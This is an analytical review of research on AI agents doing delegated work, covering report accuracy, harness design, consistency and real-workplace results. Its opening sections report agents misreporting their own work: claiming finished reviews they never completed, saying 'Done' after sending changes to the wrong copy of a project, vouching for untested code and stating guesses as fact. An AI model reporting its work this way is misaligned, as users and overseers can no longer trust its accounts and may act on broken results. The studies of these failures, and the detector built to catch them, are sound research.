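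Admitting that work is incomplete doesn't make it better. In the file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues, agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77% of the planted defects, more than the agents that falsely claimed to have finished. But the admission let users know that somebody still had to read the remaining files.

### How accurate final reports are

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 13% had three or more such claims.

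The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after real progress. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had sent them to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. An agent moving a website could make the same mistake by testing a page that the old server was still serving.

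Agents often leave skipped steps out of their reports. Smyth and colleagues' instructions asked agents to say how they had covered the work, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader still ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 misled mostly by omission. It explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in another 66%.

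Agents can also misreport the results of their checks. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent kept only the summary line of a code checker's output, which gave the number of files examined, and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. In *AgentSWE*, six of the contradicted reports came from tasks to build a new agent, and in four of those, the reporting agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

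A guess made during the work can also appear as fact in the final report. In a case about missing sound, one assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated that the component produced silence, although no test had isolated the cause. Of the 339 disputed claims, 25 presented an unproven cause as fact.

### What inaccurate reports cost the reader

After a user challenged a report, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the averages. These figures cover only problems that somebody noticed, and they leave out the time people spent reading, testing and writing between the agent's replies.

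Agents usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description for a reviewer. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 requests. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% is much higher, but it counts any unsupported claim, including claims about tests and causes. Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests and 80% of the others. Accepted requests took an average of 56 hours to merge if they were mismatched and 16 hours if they weren't. These times include waiting as well as work, and poor code could explain part of the differences in both acceptance and merge time.

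Clearly organised reports may help reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded sooner to pull requests with better-structured descriptions, though those pull requests may also have contained simpler changes. A well-organised report can still be false, so readers need a way to decide which claims to check.

Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

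The published accuracy figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. In 100 such claims, the detector would flag about 20 and miss about three unfaithful ones. A person who checked only the flagged claims would have a fifth as many to check but would accept those three. The furniture shop's owner should still test a card payment even if the detector doesn't flag the claim about it, because one false claim there could cost the shop more than all the checking.

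## How much each capability changes success in tests

Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a capability helps agents finish tasks. They can compare many models and see whether those that show more of the capability succeed more often. They can keep the model fixed and change the harness to support the capability, for example by adding a checker. Or they can train the capability directly and measure the change in success rate.

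Comparing models shows whether a capability and success go together, but not whether one causes the other. Changing only the harness does show cause, but it measures how much the harness helps, not how much the model's own skill does. An agent that succeeds more often with a checker, for example, may be no better at checking its own work. Training a model in a skill comes closest to isolating that skill's effect, provided researchers test the same model before and after on tasks unlike those it trained on, which few studies do.

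### Stronger models tend to be better at everything

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, measured the working habits of 80 models across 27,803 runs. One habit was planfulness, which is how often a model says what it will do next. More planful models succeeded more often (correlation 0.38), but they also tended to be newer (0.42). Planning may have helped them succeed, or newer models may plan more and also be better at other things.

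A second habit in the same data shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Models that more often wrote words like "we", "please" and "thanks" succeeded less often (−0.31), but good manners are unlikely to make an agent fail. These models were also much older (−0.68). A partial correlation removes the part of a link that release date could explain:

$$r_{hs \cdot d} = \frac{r_{hs} - r_{hd}\,r_{sd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{hd}^2)(1-r_{sd}^2)}}$$

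Here *h* is the habit, *s* is success and *d* is release date. If release date and success correlated at 0.5, the link between polite wording and failure would nearly disappear (0.05), and the link between planfulness and success would fall to 0.22. Some other difference between planful models and the rest could explain even that remaining link. The success rates are also raw averages, unadjusted for differences in which tasks each model attempted.

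Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores a few underlying factors could explain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% among 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests, and its largest component explained about half of the variation. Earlier analyses disagreed about the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a study of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, while a later study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation.

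A general factor makes skills correlate even when they have no direct link. If one factor explains 75% of the variation in each of two tests, and nothing else links them, their scores will correlate at 0.75; if it explains half, they will correlate at 0.5. The correlation of about 0.35 that Lin and colleagues report between budget awareness and success could therefore arise without a direct link between the two.

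These figures also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, only a little below the 0.79 for tests from the same category. But it warns that correlations are higher when the models come from different years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A general score is therefore less reliable for choosing between two current models than these figures suggest.

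Skill at agent tasks seems partly separate from general ability. Epoch AI's second component was higher for models that did well on agent tests such as OSWorld but worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. *APTBench* (2025) found that general test scores predicted agent scores poorly, perhaps because many models' general scores had become nearly equal.

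It also isn't clear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI suggests that one underlying ability may improve everything, or that developers may work on many separate abilities at once. In the first case, a stronger model should also be better at noticing its own mistakes, whereas in the second, developers would have to train it to do so. These analyses used general benchmarks, so they can't show which explanation applies to self-monitoring or budget awareness.

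### How much the harness matters

Keeping the model fixed removes this confounder, but estimates of the harness's effect differ widely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared model and harness combinations on many benchmarks. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. In tests of scientific agents, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributed 45% of the explained variation to the model and less than 4% to the harness.

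Changing the harness can still halve a model's score on a particular test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with a harness made for software repair and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. A harness can do badly on one kind of work but have a fairly good average across many kinds, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

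### LongHorizon-Harness

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among three roles. A manager records what the task requires and what is finished, and chooses the next subtask. An executor starts with an empty context and carries out that subtask. An auditor, which can inspect files and screens but not change them, then checks the result. The manager marks work complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. On the website job, the executor's report that the contact form works would not count until the auditor had checked for a delivered test message.

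| Test | Model | Success without it | Success with it | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work using both the screen and the command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
| 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not given |

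The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing. Both conditions ran the same model in Claude Code with the same settings and three runs per task, and the new harness succeeded more often while using fewer tokens. Software engineering and system administration accounted for 18 of the 20 additional successes in 267 runs. The success rate in data science fell from 79% to 67%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the harness helps most when a task produces something that can be inspected, such as an installed program, and less when the task depends on a hidden scoring rule.

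In the OSWorld 2.0 comparison, Ma and colleagues changed more than the harness. In the original results from *OSWORLD 2.0*, Qwen worked only through the screen, with its reasoning turned off. Ma and colleagues gave it a command line and turned reasoning on, and either change could have raised its score. They also added the command line in their tests with Claude Opus 4.7. With the harness, Claude solved eight tasks it had failed in the original setup and failed three it had solved. With so few tasks, chance could produce a difference that large.

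The WeaveBench figure overstates the improvement on a typical task. A run passes if it scores at least 0.8. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.835, less sharply than the pass rate. On the 17 game tasks, the number of passes doubled from five to ten, but four of the five new passes were on tasks that had already scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and their scores rose by 0.14 or less. Most of the rise in the average came from six other tasks on which the original run had scored almost nothing, and only one of those six passed.

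Ma and colleagues never removed one role while keeping the others, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Their token counts don't measure that either, only how much each role was used. The manager used 2% to 8% of the tokens, the auditor 19% to 38%, and the executor the rest.

Individual runs suggest that the record and the audit can both help. In one task, the original agent noticed that a dialog in a network analysis program wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the new harness, the manager recorded which evidence was still missing, later executors collected it, and the score was 0.92. In another task, the original agent stopped once the headings in a document looked right, while the auditor in the new harness read the underlying file to confirm that all 15 had the right style. Ma and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate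 the design, so the cases aren't evidence of how often each role matters.

### Testing components separately

Zheng and colleagues also tested a final check on their 104 everyday tasks, both alone and combined with decomposition. The checker compared the finished work with the original request and started a repair if it found a fault.

| OneDayAgent setup | Average score | Tasks scoring zero | Average time |
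|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 9 | 28 minutes |
| Decomposition only | 0.804 | 3 | 38 minutes |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 5 | 54 minutes |

Checking appears to raise scores about as much as decomposition does, and in much less time, but part of its gain probably came from ordinary variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues report that the setup with checking alone made repairs on only 3.9% of tasks, or about four. To explain the whole improvement, those repairs would have had to add an average of 0.87 each to a score that can't exceed 1. The number of tasks scoring zero also fell by seven, more than four repairs could account for.

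Together, the two components gained less than the sum of their separate gains, which would have given 0.837. They may fix some of the same faults, but differences this small could also be noise. Compaction and saved results stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on ProgramBench, which asks them to produce whole programs, by starting from a minimal harness and adding one component at a time. The most reliable improvements came from tools for reading and editing files and from subagents with specific jobs, such as comparing the program's behaviour with what the task required. Subagents with general roles, such as software design or code writing, could lower the score, as could compaction. All the components together added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models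 ran without extended reasoning and with 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, so the components' relative benefits might differ for an agent without these limits.

Prime Agent provides less evidence about individual components, because it compares whole harnesses. Its best-known result, on the ARC-AGI-3 games, isn't from a controlled comparison. Karten and colleagues compared it with published scores for the other harnesses, because their own runs with those harnesses scored lower. They say this comparison puts their result in context but doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

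A harness can also change how an agent works without changing its results. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Still, the choice of harness had little effect on the final records relative to the noise. More planning or testing in an agent's log therefore doesn't prove that its results are better.

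### Would plain retries have done as well?

An agent that uses 2.3 times the tokens should be compared with one that has 2.3 attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, and a perfect checker picks out any success, then *m* attempts solve a share of tasks equal to

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

For WeaveBench, with *q* at 0.518 and *m* at 2.3, this gives 81%, almost exactly what LongHorizon-Harness achieved. For OSWorld 2.0, 3.6 attempts at 2.8% give about 10%, slightly more than the harness's 8.3%. (This treats output tokens as the whole cost.)

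These estimates for retries are optimistic, because agents fail some tasks every time and real checkers make mistakes. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, 2.3 attempts solve only about 60%. The harness may therefore have done much better than retries on WeaveBench, or no better. Running the original agent two or three times per task and having the auditor choose a result would show which.

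Retries can't explain the Terminal-Bench gain, since the harness used fewer tokens than a single ordinary run. They also can't explain Claude Opus 4.7's gain on the WeaveBench games, where its average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809 while token use fell by a third.

For OneDayAgent, the setup with both components took almost twice as long as the simplest setup, so a fair comparison would give the simplest setup two runs. The simplest setup scored higher on 12 of the 104 tasks, so choosing the better of its two runs might have closed some of the gap, if the agent could tell which was better.

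Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent improve a harness, then measured how many tasks the old and new versions solved at least once in a given number of attempts. On a test of predicting charges in legal cases, the new harness scored 25 percentage points higher with one attempt but only 3 points higher with 64. Most of the gain came from tasks that the old harness had already solved some of the time. The new harness solved seven tasks that the old one never had, but failed every attempt at four that the old one had solved.

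On interactive tasks, by contrast, more attempts did not help an agent that repeated a faulty procedure each time. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness always repeated the original question in its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the old harness solved 83% at least once in 128 attempts, while the new versions solved 89% to 92%.

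Kim and colleagues counted attempts rather than tokens, so a harness that used more tokens per attempt would have an unfair advantage. Counting a task as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds also assumes a perfect checker that can identify the successful one. The owner of the furniture firm can't let an agent move the website 128 times and keep the best result, so success on the first attempt matters more to them than in a test.

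### Whether stronger models gain less

On software repair, better harnesses help weaker models more. Hu and colleagues cite public results in which a harness called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. On open-ended work, such as building a whole program, they found stronger models could gain more from better harnesses. A complicated harness gives the model more tools and instructions to manage, which weaker models often couldn't use well.

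Averaged over nine tests of long inputs, which use different scales, Prime Agent raised GLM-5.2's score by about 10 points, Claude Opus 5's by 2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1. These gains are measured against Pi, a general harness, for GLM-5.2, and against harnesses made by Opus's and Sol's own developers for those two models. The smaller gains for Opus and Sol could mean that stronger models need less help, or that their usual harnesses already provided it.

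LongHorizon-Harness gives a cleaner comparison on the WeaveBench games, where both models started in Claude Code. Qwen's average score rose by 0.209 and Opus's by 0.129, but Opus had less room to improve. Qwen gained 44% of the points it had been missing, and Opus gained 40%. The models differed more in token use. Qwen used about three times as many tokens as before, while Opus used fewer. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus needed fewer rounds of correction. This is weak evidence because it covers only 17 tasks and two models, and neither model is among the strongest now available.

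### Training one part of the system

*HarnessBridge* (2026) comes closest to training one capability and testing it on different tasks. It trained a controller for the harness on records of software repairs, then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the success rate was 33.7%, 11.2 points higher than with an existing harness, and token use fell by 42%. With GLM-4.7-Flash, success was 8.4 points higher and token use fell by 77%. Because token use fell, plain retries can't explain the gains. But the training changed the controller, not the model doing the task, so the gains don't show that the model itself became better at managing its work.

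Stopping at the right time is easier to train separately. *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts the gain from further attempts and stops when it is too small. Under the same token limit, its results were better on average than those of FailFast, another early-stopping method. Lin and colleagues also estimated large savings from early stopping, but only by replaying finished runs.

Success rates can hide the reason an agent stopped. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had to search a source that kept returning useless results. When told they had eight actions, they typically answered at the eighth. With a budget of 16, they waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many tool calls, without succeeding more often. For several models, stating a budget led to at least as much success as having the harness enforce a stopping rule. The agents were just using all the actions they had,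 but an owner looking only at success would think they knew when to give up.

### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how far users can rely on them. Suppose both succeed in 80% of runs, but one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and the second on only about 33%. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check every result from the second.

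Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference with

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, and one with three successes in five scores only 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so *C* means little without the success rate. With five runs per task, an agent whose every result was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average and not zero.

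Researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA's research questions and on simulated customer service. The latest version of their paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency. Consistency remained low for every model, even as accuracy rose over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in different orders.

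An overall reliability score, which averaged consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and the accuracy of stated confidence, also improved little. It rose moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still change the result. The score depends on weighting its three parts equally, and the evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each. The customer service test had only 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed. Newer models may be more consistent.

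A harness can make an agent more consistent without enabling it to solve new tasks. Kim and colleagues found mostly this effect on legal cases, where 21 of the 25 points gained came from tasks the agent could solve with either harness. Greater consistency still helps someone who delegates a job only once.

### The evidence for each capability

The effects below come from different tests and measures, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which capabilities matter more. For example, the evidence on using feedback comes from improving the feedback, not the model's ability to use it.

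| Capability | Best evidence of an effect | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the goal and the work | Ma and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Success rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens | The harness also added an independent auditor |
| Dividing the work into parts | Zheng and colleagues, decomposition only | Average score rose from 0.771 to 0.804 | Chance could explain part of the gain, and runs took 38% longer |
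| Using feedback | Yen and colleagues, critiques with and without access to the requirements | Share of missed requirements repaired rose from 36.8% to 73.8% | It varied the quality of the feedback, not the model's skill |
| Noticing mistakes | *Locating Hidden Failures*, a trained reviewer choosing among runs | Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% | It needs about five finished runs per task |
| Managing a budget | Liu and colleagues, a notice of the remaining searches | Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points | Some gains are within the noise, and the models date from 2025 |
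| Asking for help | Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 on tool-use tasks with missing information | Tasks solved at least once in three runs rose from 42% to 74% | The researchers removed the information deliberately, so ordinary tasks may gain less |

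## How agents do on real delegated work

Benchmark tasks come with full instructions and a fixed rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Real work often depends on things colleagues already know, and a person can reject the result for reasons they never wrote down. OpenAI, METR and the research group Epoch AI have each given parts of their own work to agents and published the results.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

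In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, had used coding agents since January. By mid-August, agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

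For someone who can't supervise the work, those interventions matter as much as the success rate. If *s* is the success rate and *i* is the share of successes that involved an intervention, then

$$P(\text{success without intervention}) = s(1-i)$$

If agents succeed on 60% of long tasks and people step in during 55% of those successes, 27% of tasks succeed without help. Agents left alone might succeed more often than that, because some interventions may only save time.

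A second study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

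Part of that difference may come from how often a training run needs attention. If three quarters of the runs were healthy, an agent that always reported "no problems" would be right 75% of the time. An agent writing inference code has no such easy way to succeed, because its code has to work. OpenAI's figure would be a better measure of monitoring skill if it covered only the runs in which something went wrong.

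### How firm the success rates are

A model that classifies outcomes can make mistakes, for example by relying on a confident closing message, as the judges in Advani's tests did. OpenAI's September study reduced this risk by counting only tasks for which the classifier could determine the outcome, but didn't remove it. If a classifier counted one failure in five as a success and made no other mistakes, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 33%.

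A constant error of this kind couldn't produce the rise from 23% to 46%, and would make the measured improvement smaller than the real one. The rise would be suspect only if the error had become more common, for example because newer agents write more convincing reports.

The September study also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and half of the rest succeeded, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. It would probably be nearer the lower end if uncertain tasks tend to be open-ended, where success is hard to recognise and agents do worse. OpenAI didn't publish the share of uncertain tasks, so readers can't calculate the actual range.

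Changes in what researchers delegate could also move the average success rate. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks. If monitoring grows from half of the work to 70%, the average rises from 52% to 63%, even though the agents are no better at either. Such a shift is plausible, because the September study found that agents' output had grown especially fast in monitoring and technical help.

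The same study found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would push success rates down. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ widely in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of easier tasks by giving its March and October agents the same sample of tasks.

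High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, so the success rates apply mainly to carrying out work a person has already chosen. They are weak evidence of whether an agent could decide what to research.

### Two hours at work and a week in tests

Faisal reports that recent models can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from its own work suggests a much shorter horizon. If every task in that group took 2.8 hours, METR's curve with its slope, β, set to 1 would predict that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, one-seventeenth of a 40-hour week.

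Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmark trends therefore greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The projected horizons are themselves estimates of METR horizons, based on models' scores on Epoch AI's general index.

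Much of the gap could arise because METR uses the times of people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. If newcomers at OpenAI took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as they did on METR's own code, a horizon of 2.4 hours for an insider would equal 12 to 43 hours for a newcomer, reaching a full working week at the upper end. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to between two- and sevenfold.

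This explanation is conjecture. OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take, and METR's ratio comes from faults in a single organisation's code. Even if the explanation is right, it wouldn't make the agents more useful to OpenAI, because a researcher who delegates a task they could do in three hours saves at most three hours, however long a newcomer would have needed.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and simpler to check.

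### Work that calls for judgment

In METR's November assessment, Kinniment and colleagues similarly found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, and that they show weaker judgment than experts when they lack clear, fast feedback.

A time horizon counts eight hours of a rare specialist's work the same as eight hours of routine programming, even though an employer pays far more for the specialist. If more expensive tasks tend to need scarcer expertise, an agent's horizon will overstate how much of an expert's work the agent can take over. Expensive tasks could also be harder for agents for some other reason, such as having fewer examples in the training data.

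To test judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Quick feedback is hard to get on this task because a designer may not learn that an evaluation is too easy, or that models can cheat on it, until after running it on several models.

Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than its standard for an evaluation it would use, but the second does show that models have improved considerably at the task.

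The judges were METR researchers, who know which evaluations the organisation already has and what it wants to learn next. An outside expert without this knowledge, given the same instructions, might also have produced designs that they had no use for.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Missing background explains this result less well, because the argument is on the page and scoring it requires no knowledge of METR's plans. But the quality of a philosophical argument can't be checked automatically. A model could fall short because it misses flaws or gives some virtues more weight than people do.

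Research may be the hardest case. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which the researchers behind two unpublished papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then tried to answer them with thousands of dollars' worth of access to models. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and with such a large budget, a lack of money is an unlikely reason for failure. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment tests whether an agent can abandon a poor hypothesis and find a better one, which most automatically scored benchmarks don't require.

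### Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the context they needed and use tools, as an employee would.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of requirements they meet on the rubric Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

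An agent can score 65% and still rarely meet all of a task's requirements. With an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models scored many of their points on the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

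In one case, GPT-6 Astra budgeted poorly and didn't notice its mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The empty answers were a reason to check the setup, and a second trial with a larger budget would probably have exposed the mistake.

Another failure had more to do with taste. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A lack of reference material probably doesn't explain the difference, but the designer may have benefited from years of colleagues' comments, which finished charts don't show.

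The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the company now partly automates that step. The average score therefore understates how much of Epoch's work agents could take over.

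The main result held for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks in November and found that none met the standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index.

### Code that passes its tests

Code that passes automatic tests isn't always good enough for people to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human-written changes. Some broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, and others were poorly written.

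Suppose 80% of an agent's changes pass the tests and maintainers would accept half of those. The agent's success rate is then 80% by the tests and 40% by the maintainers' standard. Even if the tests never reject good code, they let through two thirds of the unacceptable changes (*f* = 0.67 in the checker formula). An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will therefore often stop at a change that maintainers would reject.

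METR tested agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. The tested agents also had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's review, whereas human programmers normally do, so METR's result applies only to first submissions.

Reviewers seem more generous in everyday use. In data from Gong and colleagues, they accepted 80% of agents' pull requests whose descriptions matched the code. This higher acceptance rate may reflect developers' choices as much as the agents' skill, because developers often decide which of an agent's changes to submit and may correct them first. Many everyday changes are also probably smaller than the repairs in SWE-bench.

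Outside software, professional standards have been a larger obstacle. A comment under Hong and colleagues' post cites results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed files for 35.7%. The results include GPT-5 but predate the current models, so the rate is out of date. The reasons for failure are more informative. An agent could catch many incomplete or malformed files by opening them before it finished, but recognising that a complete design looks amateurish takes a different skill.

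### What could explain the gaps

Weaknesses in several of the capabilities that matter in tests could contribute to these failures, but so could missing background knowledge and stricter standards. The explanations below are conjecture, because none of the studies tested them against each other.

| Gap | Capability that may be lacking | Other explanation | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
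| Long tasks at OpenAI often need intervention | Asking for missing information early | Researchers step in to save time or because they change their minds | Leave a random sample of tasks alone until the agent finishes |
| METR's staff find AI-designed evaluations of little use | Judging quality without a test | The staff know what METR needs and the instructions don't say | Give outside experts the same instructions |
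| Epoch's tasks fall short of its standard | Checking the result against the whole request | Employees' first drafts might fall short too | Grade employees' first drafts with the same rubric |
| Maintainers reject code that passes its tests | Finding requirements that the tests don't cover | Projects have conventions that nobody has written down | Let the agent revise its work after one review |

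Missing background can substantially reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than half as many. A busy colleague's request could easily leave out as much. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction, which fits this explanation.

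Background knowledge and capability are hard to separate completely, because a capable agent can find information it lacks. Opus 4.5, for example, recovered more than half of its lost performance once it could ask questions. At OpenAI, an agent could in principle search old experiments, read the code and ask the researcher about anything still unclear. If it fails because it never looked, that is partly a failure of capability, but better searching and asking won't help when the only person who knows the answer has left the company.

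Stricter standards, by contrast, can make the same piece of work count as a failure instead of a success. A benchmark might accept a chart with the right numbers, while Epoch also requires that readers can understand it quickly. Part of the gap between results on benchmarks and on real work would then come from these extra requirements, even if the agent does equally well on the requirements that both share.

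Feedback might help agents meet those standards, as it did on *RefineBench* when it identified the checklist items that models had missed. Epoch could test this on its own tasks by returning each draft with a list of unmet requirements and grading the second version. An employee would still have to find the faults, which for some tasks could take longer than doing the work from the start.
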